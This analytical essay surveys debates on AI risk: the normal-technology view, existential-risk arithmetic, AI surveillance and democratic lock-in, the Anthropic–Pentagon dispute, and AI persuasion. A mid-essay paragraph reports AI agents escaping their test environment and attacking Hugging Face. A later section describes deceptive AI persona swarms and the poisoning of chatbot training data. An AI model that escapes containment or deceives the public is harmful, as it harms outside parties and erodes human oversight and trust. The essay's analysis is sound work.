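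Instead of restricting AI, they propose building resilience, the capacity to limit harm when something goes wrong. This includes stronger cyberdefences, a protected free press, early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers, all of which would help whether or not superintelligence arrives. They argue that confining powerful AI to a few licensed companies would reduce resilience by concentrating power and leaving everyone exposed to the same failures. They would rather encourage competition and open models. They accept that this could make a superintelligence harder to control if they are wrong, so they want governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

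Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, mass surveillance, concentrated power and democratic decline matter far more than a machine takeover. They say these risks are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. However, they do not explain in any detail why an AI-supported dictatorship would eventually fall, and they explicitly leave out military AI. This is a large omission because armed forces that never refuse an order are central to the argument for lasting rule. Their evidence that hospitals and factories adopt technology slowly doesn't show that an ambitious government would be slow to adopt tools for staying in power.

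### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said about 2026

AI agents became much more capable in the year after the essay appeared. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture in Seoul on 9 July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said the framework still held, unless a future discontinuity made AI's later effects unlike its earlier ones. His main example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.

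He supported this with his team's reliability tests of models from three leading companies, released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically over that period, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Two agents can both score 70 per cent on an ordinary benchmark but differ in reliability. One might complete the same 70 per cent of tasks every time, so an employer could safely give it those tasks. The other might fail unpredictably on any task, which would make it nearly useless without supervision.

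Narayanan took recursive self-improvement seriously but doubted that it would lead directly to superintelligence. AI improves fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, and much of science is not like that. Even a brilliant system would have to wait for clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years. To test whether agents could do research, his team gave them a few thousand dollars and a problem that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. In August, according to the list of essays in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, the two published early evidence from two case studies, under the title *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Two case studies are limited evidence, and as the "yet" in the title implies, agents might later be able to do such research.

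Critics think the exception for discontinuities may soon matter more than the rule. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) wrote in May that people might soon be able to build a system smart enough to develop its own successor, which would utterly transform the economy. As a co-founder of Anthropic, Jack Clark knows the technology well and has a stake in its importance. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had already argued that an intelligence explosion was approaching fast when he debated Narayanan in Limitless' *AI DEBATE*. A 2026 critique, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the original essay remains popular mainly because people want it to be true, but even if this is so, it isn't evidence against the essay's argument.

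Another criticism accepts that AI is changing the economy slowly but disputes that its dangers will grow slowly too. In May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor answered a critic who feared that AI was quickly becoming dangerous in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. He argued that new abilities emerge in AI systems in a way that sets them apart from earlier technologies, and that governments may need to restrict what companies release. Narayanan and Kapoor responded that governments have barely tried resilience. The Berkman Klein Center's 2026 piece of the same title quotes their remark that "getting our policy act together is hard, but important". They are surely right about that, but the critic's point stands. An attacker does not have to reorganise a factory before using AI, so slow diffusion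 through the economy may not slow misuse.

Events later that summer tested another part of the framework. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, describes how agents that OpenAI was evaluating in July broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Narayanan gave his lecture before the attack became public, and no title on the pair's list of main essays, which runs to August, refers to it.

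The attack fits their framework fairly easily. The developer had failed to isolate its agents, and the obvious remedies are tighter access controls and better monitoring, much as they recommend. But the attack weakens their argument about the paperclip robot. They assumed that dangerous behaviour would show up during testing, when it could do little harm. Here it did show up during testing, but the agents still attacked an outside company. If testing a capable agent can itself cause harm, developers need strong containment before they know whether the agent is safe.

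### How a high risk can weaken the case for reducing it

The philosopher David Thorstad grants high estimates of existential risk for the sake of argument and questions what follows from them. If every century carries the same risk r, humanity can expect to last 1/r centuries, including the one in which catastrophe strikes. With a risk of 20 per cent per century, that is five centuries. Halving the risk in the present century alone raises the expected total from 5 to 5.5:

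1 + (0.9 × 5) = 5.5

The gain is only fifty years because the people it saves face the same 20 per cent risk in every later century. Removing one percentage point of risk from the present century would add five years to the expected future. If the risk were 1 per cent in every century, removing that point would add a hundred years. So the more dangerous someone thinks the world will remain, the less they should expect to gain from making one century safer. Cremer and Kemp cite the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate of a one in two chance of collapse or extinction by 2100. If that risk recurred every century, humanity could expect only two more centuries, far short of the billion years that make its future look so valuable.

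The usual reply is that humanity may be passing through an unusually risky period, after which it would reach what Ord calls existential security. The table compares some imagined cases, with futures measured in centuries.

| Risk per century | Expected future | With this century's risk halved | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% always | 5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 1% always | 100 | 100.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% this century, then 1% | 81 | 91 | 10 |
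| 20% this century, then 0.1% | 801 | 901 | 100 |
| 20% for ten centuries, then 0.1% | 112 | 126 | 14 |

If the risk drops to 0.1 per cent after this century, halving it now is worth 200 times as much as it would be if the risk never fell. But the reply must assume that the drop comes soon, is very large and lasts. As the last row shows, most of the gain disappears if safety is ten centuries away, because humanity will probably not survive long enough to enjoy it.

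People who hope for a lasting drop in risk need to explain what would cause it. A well-behaved superintelligence might protect humanity, or governments might build institutions that control every dangerous technology. Either would have to keep working for a thousand centuries to match the fourth row. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could make institutions that stable, but the same methods could preserve a tyranny. Part of the case for protecting the distant future may therefore depend on the kind of permanence that people who fear lock-in want to avoid.

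The argument also assumes that each century is worth the same. If every surviving century were 10 per cent more valuable than the last, for example because the population was growing, the gain in the first row would rise from 0.5 to about 0.9. Much faster growth could make the gain enormous, though a population cannot keep growing for ever on one planet.

Even if the argument is right, extinction remains a serious concern. In a world of eight billion people, cutting the risk of everyone dying from 20 to 10 per cent would save 800 million lives in expectation. That is an excellent reason to act, even without counting future generations. But the argument does weaken the further claim that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly more important than anything else.

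### Facts, values and priorities

Narayanan and Kapoor's main dispute with the existential framing is about facts. They expect slow diffusion and effective control, and they have named the kind of discontinuity that would prove them wrong. If scientists somehow established that advanced AI had a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone this century, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to change their minds about a great deal.

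Cremer and Kemp could accept the finding and keep most of their criticism, because they object to a definition based on lost future value and to a small group deciding which dangers and remedies others must live with. Even with a better estimate, people would still have to decide how much freedom to give up for safety. Cremer and Kemp also dispute some facts, such as whether governments can halt a technology.

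Müller and Spielkamp are mainly concerned with priorities, though their reasons are partly moral. They say they take long-term risks seriously. If there were a well-supported estimate that the risk of extinction was 30 per cent, their complaint about false precision would no longer apply, and they would presumably want much more done to prevent extinction. They would still deny that the risk justified overriding the rights of people alive today.

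Thorstad's argument would also survive a higher estimate of the present danger, provided that later centuries were just as dangerous. Here he challenges only the priority that people infer from the facts and the utilitarian values, not the facts or values themselves. Evidence that the danger will soon pass would be a better reply.

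## Would AI surveillance make the loss of democracy permanent?

Narayanan and Kapoor think mass surveillance is a very serious danger but probably not an existential one, while Finnveden and his co-authors think a regime with AGI could last for millions of years. Nobody has observed such a regime, but governments have been buying AI to watch people for more than ten years, so there is some evidence about what this surveillance does for them.

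Surveillance would make the loss of democracy permanent only if it suppressed opposition, the suppression kept rulers in power longer than they would otherwise have lasted, and nothing else could remove them. There is fairly good evidence that surveillance suppresses opposition, but much less that this keeps rulers in power longer. No evidence could directly establish that a regime will never end.

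### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether facial recognition helps China's government keep control, and whether the government's purchases help the companies that make it. They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched about three million government contracts and found some 28,000 between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. In one contract from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

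Police buy more surveillance where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison between places could make the technology seem to cause the protests it was meant to prevent. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside police control. A statistical procedure selected the best predictors of unrest in each prefecture (the level of government below the province) from 18 weather variables and their combinations. It also took account of whether people were protesting elsewhere in China on the same day, because weather that favours protest has little effect when people aren't angry.

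Unrest led to more purchases of facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. The increase was between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations when estimated using only the unrest that weather predicted.

The purchases then seem to have reduced unrest. In a prefecture with an average stock of the technology, an increase of one standard deviation in protest-friendly weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation above average, the same weather raised unrest by about 0.69, or a quarter less. A similar increase in the combined stock of software and high-resolution cameras cut the weather's effect by at least half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, which suggests that the reduction depended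 on the ability to analyse the pictures.

AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no detectable effect on unrest either. This makes it less likely that well-run local governments simply had fewer protests and more technology of every kind.

The companies gained too. A company that won its first security contract after a period of unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Some were for commercial customers. Such companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. In this industry, repression seems to have helped fund innovation, whereas Caplan thought that a closed regime would slowly fall behind freer rivals.

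These results have limits. Unlike the weather, the stock of AI was under people's control, so places that bought a lot of it may have differed in ways the checks missed. The main estimate is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level with some sets of controls but not with others. The reduction of a quarter applies only to the effect of favourable weather on unrest, not to all unrest. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

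The study's data end in 2020, before language models could read and summarise private messages on a large scale, so it cannot show whether newer systems suppress opposition more effectively or whether people have learned to avoid them. It also covers only one technology in one unusually capable state.

### Why quiet streets may not mean a secure regime

Fewer protests could mean that police arrested the organisers, or that people stayed at home because they expected the cameras to identify them. Counts of protests cannot distinguish between these causes, and people may be just as unhappy with the government in either case.

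In a hypothetical town of 100 people, everyone dislikes the rulers. One person will protest alone, ten more will join once they see somebody protesting, and the remaining 89 will join once they see ten protesters. If nobody interferes, the whole town ends up protesting. If surveillance lets the police detain that one person at home, nobody protests. The town then looks calm, but the other 99 people are as discontented as before. If a fire or a rise in food prices makes any one of them willing to protest first, the rest will follow.

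The calm therefore depends on the police hardly ever missing the first person. AI might be very good at finding that person, which is why the Chinese results are worrying. But a government that frightens people into silence also makes its own job harder, because software can find complaints in private messages only while people still write them.

In November 2022, after a deadly apartment fire in Urumqi, people in many Chinese cities protested against COVID-19 restrictions despite the cameras. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. The protests did not seriously threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, so they show only that surveillance had not made collective protest impossible.

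East Germany is a better example of why suppressing opposition doesn't guarantee a regime's survival. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and well over 100,000 informers in a country of roughly 16 million people. On 9 October that year, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the security forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall fell a month later. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but this was of little use once the Soviet Union would not intervene and the security forces would not shoot.

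Preventing protests also does nothing to stop a sceptic from rising through the ruling party, which Caplan considered the greatest threat. A ruler could use AI to watch senior officials too, but whoever ran the system would be very well placed to replace him.

A direct test would compare how long similar regimes last with and without AI surveillance. But facial recognition has not been in wide use long enough to show much about how long governments last, and the governments that invest most in it may already have been secure. China's government, for example, had been in power for more than sixty years before it bought any of these systems. The best substitute is the record of how often countries have regained democracy after losing it in other ways.

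### How often countries have recovered

*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) examines every episode since 1900 of "autocratization", a substantial and sustained decline in how democratic a country is. It uses scores from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in which thousands of experts rate countries on measures such as election fairness and press freedom.

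A decline counts as reversed under their definition if a substantial improvement follows within about five years of its end and is partly a reaction to it. Zambia qualifies because the opposition mobilised in response to the government's restrictions on free expression and assembly in the 2010s, and won the 2021 election. Ghana doesn't qualify because its move to democracy began in 1992, more than ten years after the coup that had ended its previous democracy. By then the coup's leader had rebuilt the country's institutions, and the coup and the move to democracy were no longer part of a single process.

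Reversals are common. The working paper found that 48 per cent of declines since 1900 were reversed, and 70 per cent of those in the last 30 years. The published version (2025) gives slightly higher figures, 52 and 73 per cent. In about 90 per cent of the reversals, the country ended up at least roughly as democratic as it had been before the decline.

But the definition concerns the direction of change, so a dictatorship that became harsher and then relaxed again also counts as a reversal. The relevant cases for the loss of democracy are declines that began in democracies, and a policy brief by the V-Dem Institute gives figures for those that were reversed after the democracy broke down.

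| Declines included | Share reversed since 1900 | Share reversed in the last 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| All declines, wherever they began | 52% | 73% |
| Declines that began in a democracy, reversed after it broke down | 46% | 42% |

The brief describes the second kind of recovery as increasingly common, but it seems to have become slightly less common as a share of declines. The rise in the first row is probably due largely to countries that were never very democratic. A decline is also hard to stop, since about 80 per cent of democracies that enter one break down, according to the V-Dem Institute.

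Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) are even more pessimistic in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*. They examined 68 U-turns, in which a country returned to roughly its earlier level of democracy, and found that in 36 of them the country was not a democracy at either the start or the end. Among countries that did return to democracy before 1994, more than 80 per cent kept it at that level for at least five years. Since then only Mali and Malawi have done so, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

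One reason is that authoritarian governments leave loyal officials behind. In Poland, the Constitutional Tribunal obstructed the government that took office in 2023, because the previous ruling party had filled the court with its supporters. Another is that opposition leaders may come to like the powers they once condemned. Zambia's president, Hakainde Hichilema, whom his predecessor had imprisoned, began with reforms such as legalising criticism of the president. His government has since prevented opposition parties from organising and introduced an intrusive cybercrime law.

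Surveillance systems seem especially likely to outlast the governments that install them. A president elected on a promise of freedom will inherit the cameras, the databases and the staff who know how to use them. She can probably think of good reasons to keep the system, such as catching terrorists or the former dictator's allies, and if she does, the next president will inherit it too.

The two sets of findings are more compatible than they seem. If most declines are reversed and most recent recoveries fail, many countries are moving back and forth between more and less democratic government. This is bad for the people who live there, but it is almost the opposite of lock-in. Bianchi and colleagues' finding that democracy has become fragile does not show that dictatorships now last longer.

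Democracy is nonetheless declining worldwide. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries that were becoming less democratic in 2025 and 18 that were becoming more democratic. Twenty years earlier the numbers were 12 and 27. About 74 per cent of the world's people now live in autocracies. V-Dem no longer classifies the United States as a liberal democracy, mainly because the presidency has gained power at the expense of Congress and the courts, though US elections have been largely unaffected so far. Many of the 44 governments use fairly traditional methods, such as censoring the media (32 governments) and repressing civil society (30).

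### Why the past may be a poor guide

Almost every recovery in these records happened when rulers still needed many people to cooperate. Nord and colleagues list the ways a decline provokes its own reversal: citizens mobilise, voters remove the government, elites unite against the leader, or the leader makes a mistake. AI could interfere with each of these. Surveillance makes it easier to find organisers and to see which ministers have been talking to each other.

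AI's effect on governments' mistakes is harder to predict. In 1948 Costa Rica's government annulled an election result, which set off a civil war and led to a more democratic system within a few years. With good AI advice, the government might have foreseen the danger. But an AI adviser trained to please its owner could lead to worse mistakes, especially if frightened officials fed it false information.

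By making dictatorships last longer, AI could nearly eliminate democracy even if no dictatorship were permanent. Suppose, using invented rates, that each year 2 per cent of democracies break down and 10 per cent of dictatorships become democracies. In the long run, about 83 per cent of countries would be democracies. If AI reduced the rate at which dictatorships become democracies to 1 per cent a year, that share would fall to a third, and at 0.1 per cent it would fall below 5 per cent.

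### What would count as evidence of permanence

No data can show that a regime will last for ever. Even if 20 dictatorships with advanced AI surveillance all survived for 50 years, a combined 1,000 years of rule, each might still have a 0.3 per cent chance of falling every year. With that chance, all 20 would survive the 50 years about one time in twenty, but a regime would last a little over 300 years on average.

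Evidence that the loss of democracy would be permanent would therefore have to come from what caused past regimes to collapse. If those causes disappeared one by one, the case for permanence would strengthen even before any regime had lasted very long.

The most important change to watch for is a security force that no longer depends on people agreeing to carry out orders. Facial recognition can identify a protester, but a police officer still has to make the arrest. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and that a larger share of the new recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. This is a small step towards relying on fewer people who might refuse orders, but the police are still very far from needing no people at all. It would be far more serious if a government authorized armed machines to use force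 against its own citizens with no person able to stop them, or used machines alone to keep order during a mutiny.

Other signs would be a government that got most of its revenue from automated industry, and AI systems that switched smoothly to obeying a leader's chosen heir after he died.

Researchers could look for some of this effect in ordinary political data by comparing how often democracy recovers in countries that use a lot of AI surveillance and in similar countries that use little. If recoveries stopped in the first group but continued at the same rate in the second, that would be good evidence that AI had made recovery less likely. This evidence might take decades to collect, and it still wouldn't prove that the loss of democracy was permanent. A successful revolt against a government with automated police would be strong evidence against permanence.

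### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government that buys its AI from private companies needs their cooperation, much as earlier rulers needed soldiers and clerks. A dispute in the United States has tested how much protection this dependence offers in a country that still holds competitive elections.

According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, the dispute began when the Department of Defense, now renamed the Department of War, wanted Anthropic's model Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) specifies that the surveillance was of Americans and reports that a $200 million contract collapsed. The company was otherwise willing to help the United States fight wars.

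The law does not settle their disagreement, because American law does not ban "mass surveillance" outright. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and in 2018 the Supreme Court decided that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of somebody's location history from a phone company. But federal agencies, including the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, have bought similar data from brokers without a warrant. AI could combine many such purchases into a detailed profile of almost everyone in the country, and a government lawyer might be able to defend each step. A promise to act lawfully also gives little protection against a government that can change the law.

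The department also has a reasonable case. In a democracy, elected politicians and courts are supposed to decide what the armed forces may do, and nobody elected Anthropic. A commander also has good reason to worry about software whose maker may object to how he uses it. But a company that declines to sell a particular service leaves the decision with the government, which can still buy from someone else.

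On 3 March 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, went further than buying from someone else and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government could then also stop its contractors and suppliers from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results.

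In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" for the company's public statements about how the government should use AI. The constitution protects such speech.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) shows how both rulings can stand. The law at issue in California requires a bad motive, such as an intention to sabotage, and neither court thought Anthropic had one. The majority in Washington held that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act requires only a reasonable belief that a product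 might fail when the government needs it. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malice.

As these accounts describe the two decisions, the judges were deciding whether the government could blacklist a company that had refused to help it carry out mass surveillance with AI, not whether the government may carry out that surveillance. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that a power meant mainly for hostile or compromised suppliers may now apply to any American company whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

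The Washington ruling has had more practical effect. The department told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, and it can keep them out of its contractors' defence work. Anthropic had challenged the decision by 13 November, but the designation stays in force unless the company wins. The California injunction also remains in place.

The refusal has had mixed results as a check on power. Anthropic did not give in, it could criticise the government openly, and a judge ruled in its favour, none of which would be likely in a dictatorship. But the government can get round one company's refusal if another company with a similar model is willing to do the work. The designation also gives other companies a reason to be willing, since they might be designated too if they refuse.

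In the Washington case, the government showed that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and argued that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. That is a sensible concern about a tool that soldiers depend on. But the tendency to refuse that makes an AI system unreliable in battle might also make it decline an order to identify everyone who attended a peaceful protest. If armed forces and police choose AI systems that never refuse, they will also remove the possibility of refusal, which has helped bring down dictatorships in the past.

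## Can AI persuasion stop people from governing themselves?

A government that could talk people out of opposing it would have less need to watch or arrest them. Fears about AI persuasion combine three claims: that AI can change what individuals think, that it can change who wins an election, and that it can destroy a public's ability to notice and correct its mistakes. Voters who believe a lie and elect a bad government can remove it at the next election if they find out it is bad. If they could never find out, the mistake might last indefinitely. So only the claim about self-correction bears on humanity's long-run future, and there is much less evidence for it than for the claim about opinions.

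### What a conversation with AI does to people's opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments so far. In them, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, before and after talking to one of 19 AI models. The model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, people the AI tried to persuade moved about 9 points further towards its position than the control group did. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people had kept between 36 and 42 per cent of the initial change.

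Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point on average, a smaller effect than many people expect. Telling it to offer plenty of facts and evidence worked much better, making it 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change minds, and used it to choose what a small, freely available model said. The small model was then at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so this ability may not be limited to the largest companies.

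Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate overall. But when the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by about 16 points, with nearly 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate. Yet telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The errors seem to come mostly from packing so many claims into a conversation, so much of this influence is ordinary argument with mistakes in it, and only some of it may count as manipulation.

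A study by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* on the same day, tested whether chatbots could change support for real candidates. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to back Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the change remained a month later. They put the effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points in similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The effect may have been smaller in the US because people there had already firmly made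 up their minds about Trump.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people by 8.3 points. They had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000, but AI beat them by 4.6 points. It beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more.

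AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Whether they thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

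Five to ten months later, the change produced by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the change produced by human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect. If one conversation a month moved somebody by 9 points, and a third of the total change lasted until the next conversation, the change would level off at 13.5 points just after each conversation. This assumes the effects add up, which these experiments did not test.

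It is also unclear how much conversation itself contributes to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word written message. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, which found effects of 2.5 to 4 points, could not show that interactive or tailored messages worked better than a single generic one.

### Why the effect shrinks in an election

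The experimenters paid people to take part. A campaign has to find voters who will argue with an AI about tax policy without pay, and it competes for their attention with their families, their jobs and everything else on their phones. Its opponents can also use the same AI models to persuade the same voters.

Suppose a campaign's chatbot changes the votes of 3 per cent of the people who talk to it. If one voter in twenty talks to it, the campaign will change 0.15 per cent of votes and shift the margin between two candidates by 0.3 points. That would have reversed the result in Michigan in 2016, where Trump won by about 0.2 points, but few elections are so close. If the other side reaches as many voters with an equally persuasive chatbot, the two effects will roughly cancel out.

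*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) uses simulations to estimate that persuading a voter with AI costs between $48 and $74, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving would be useful to campaigns but would hardly transform politics. The paper concludes that chatbots probably do not yet pose a substantial threat, mainly because it is hard to get many people to talk to them about politics.

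Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, make the best case that the alarm is exaggerated. They argue that AI did not have the outsized effects people predicted on the 2024 elections, and that traditional influences mattered far more. Mass persuasion is difficult, and people's votes depend largely on their social position, culture and personal circumstances. An excerpt, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, adds that campaigns have had limited success tailoring messages to individuals, which fits the experimental results. Simon and Altay see the alarm as part of a familiar cycle of panics about new technology, and fear that it distracts from more serious threats to democracy, such as preventing eligible people from voting.

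Elections since then have mostly supported them. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin made with AI showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63 per cent of first-preference votes.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 tested AI persuasion on a larger scale. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, spending on AI-generated advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million. One advertisement showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11", but he won. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. A Democratic strategist thought that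 many of the advertisements failed because they were absurd.

Foreign campaigns had trouble finding an audience. A Russian operation called Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts and over 150,000 posts to target the United States, Israel and France. Three groups of accounts linked to China got most of their attention from their own members. American intelligence agencies judged that foreign efforts were minimal overall, though some may not have come to light.

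This evidence has two weaknesses. Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and the judgment that the advertisements failed rests largely on strategists' impressions. Most of the money also went on videos, whereas the experiments found the largest effects in conversation. The midterms therefore provide little evidence of what a persuasive chatbot could do if many people chose to talk to it.

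Many people already choose to talk to chatbots. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) cites a survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to research a contest on their ballot. About twice as many had already received election information through an AI search summary. Only 1 per cent called AI their most credible source, but people can absorb information from a source they do not especially trust. Political groups have begun advising candidates on how to influence what chatbots say about them.

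Both sides can usually use propaganda, which limits its effect, but this protection may be weaker with AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if everyone depends on the same few AI models, the companies that supply them could decide which positions the models will argue for. A slight bias in an assistant that millions of people use every day would have no rival campaign to offset it, and might be hard to notice. Hadshar's concern about AI advisers that favour their makers, as part of a route to power, would then apply to ordinary voters as well as officials.

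### How false voices could weaken a public's judgement

People can correct a bad election result later, but only if they can compare what they know. Suppose a factory has contaminated a town's water. Each family notices that its children have been ill, and people begin to ask about it online. Dozens of friendly accounts that appear to belong to neighbours reply that their own children are fine. Each family still believes its own children have been ill, but now thinks it is the only one with a problem, so nobody calls a meeting.

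*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) explains how AI could do this on a large scale. Bostrom is one of its many co-authors, and *Science* published it in 2026. The paper defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses. The agents need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

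In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency employed people to run fake Twitter accounts, but one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Such a campaign is limited by how much its staff can write and how often they repeat themselves. A swarm of AI agents could run thousands of personas around the clock, test different messages and keep the ones that work.

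The harm would begin with AI agents mapping a community, learning its slang and concerns, and joining it as ordinary members. Personas in different communities would then express the same view in different words and approve one another's posts, so that the view seemed widely supported. People often judge what is true or acceptable by what others appear to think, so some members would adopt the view, and their real friends might follow. Eventually, few of the many opinions posted in the community would be independent.

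A majority vote can become much less reliable when some voters don't judge independently. If 1,001 people vote independently on a factual question, and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 99.9 per cent of the time. If a swarm convinces 100 of them of the wrong answer, the majority will be right only about 37 per cent of the time. But if the other 901 each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will still be right more than 99 per cent of the time. A swarm would therefore do most damage on questions where people are only slightly better than chance.

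Researchers have observed some parts of this process, but not the whole of it.

| Step | What people have observed | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Producing convincing fakes cheaply | AI-made videos and fabricated news sites in several countries' politics | How many people believe them |
| Coordinating personas that remember and adapt | AI agents with memory, planning and communication, in research settings | Whether anyone has run a full political swarm |
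| Infiltrating communities | AI accounts in a Reddit forum for months | Whether a swarm could enter many communities at once |
| Creating a false consensus | Simple networks of bots that repeat a message | Whether better imitations would change most members' views |
| Reducing independent judgement | People copying one another in experiments and online | Whether a swarm could reverse important group decisions |
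| Preventing correction | No known case caused by a swarm | Whether it can happen, and whether a public would recover |

The Reddit case was an experiment in which researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts in a debating forum without telling its members. One account posed as a rape survivor. The members found out in April 2025, after the researchers had told the moderators. The episode shows that AI can pass for human in a community that argues carefully, but not that it can take over such a community.

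A swarm might also influence people through the chatbots they use to check facts. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The articles are probably meant to be picked up by the software that collects training data for AI models. If enough of them ended up in that data, a chatbot might repeat a false story to people who asked it whether the story was true.

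AI persuasion may do as much harm by spreading doubt as by changing beliefs. Once people know that any account might be artificial, a politician can dismiss real critics as bots. Schroeder and colleagues worry that growing doubts about courts and electoral commissions could make people accept emergency measures, such as postponing an election. This might begin with a case like Romania's, where the constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024 after intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok. The court may have been right, but it cancelled a vote on suspicion of manipulation when nobody could measure how many people the campaign had persuaded. Romanians were still able to choose a president when they voted again within six months.

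Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how people and companies respond. People may move to smaller groups where they know one another, or rely more on professional journalists. Social media companies also have a commercial reason to act before fake accounts drive real users away, though they may tolerate fakes that keep people engaged. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, in which people can hardly hold a public debate, assumes such defences have failed.

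The midterms offer some reassurance, because voters who had seen a lot of AI-made propaganda still rejected many of the candidates it supported. But Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that election results cannot measure a gradual loss of trust in institutions. Such a loss could go unnoticed for years. Falling trust is also ambiguous evidence, since people who distrust a dishonest government are judging it correctly.

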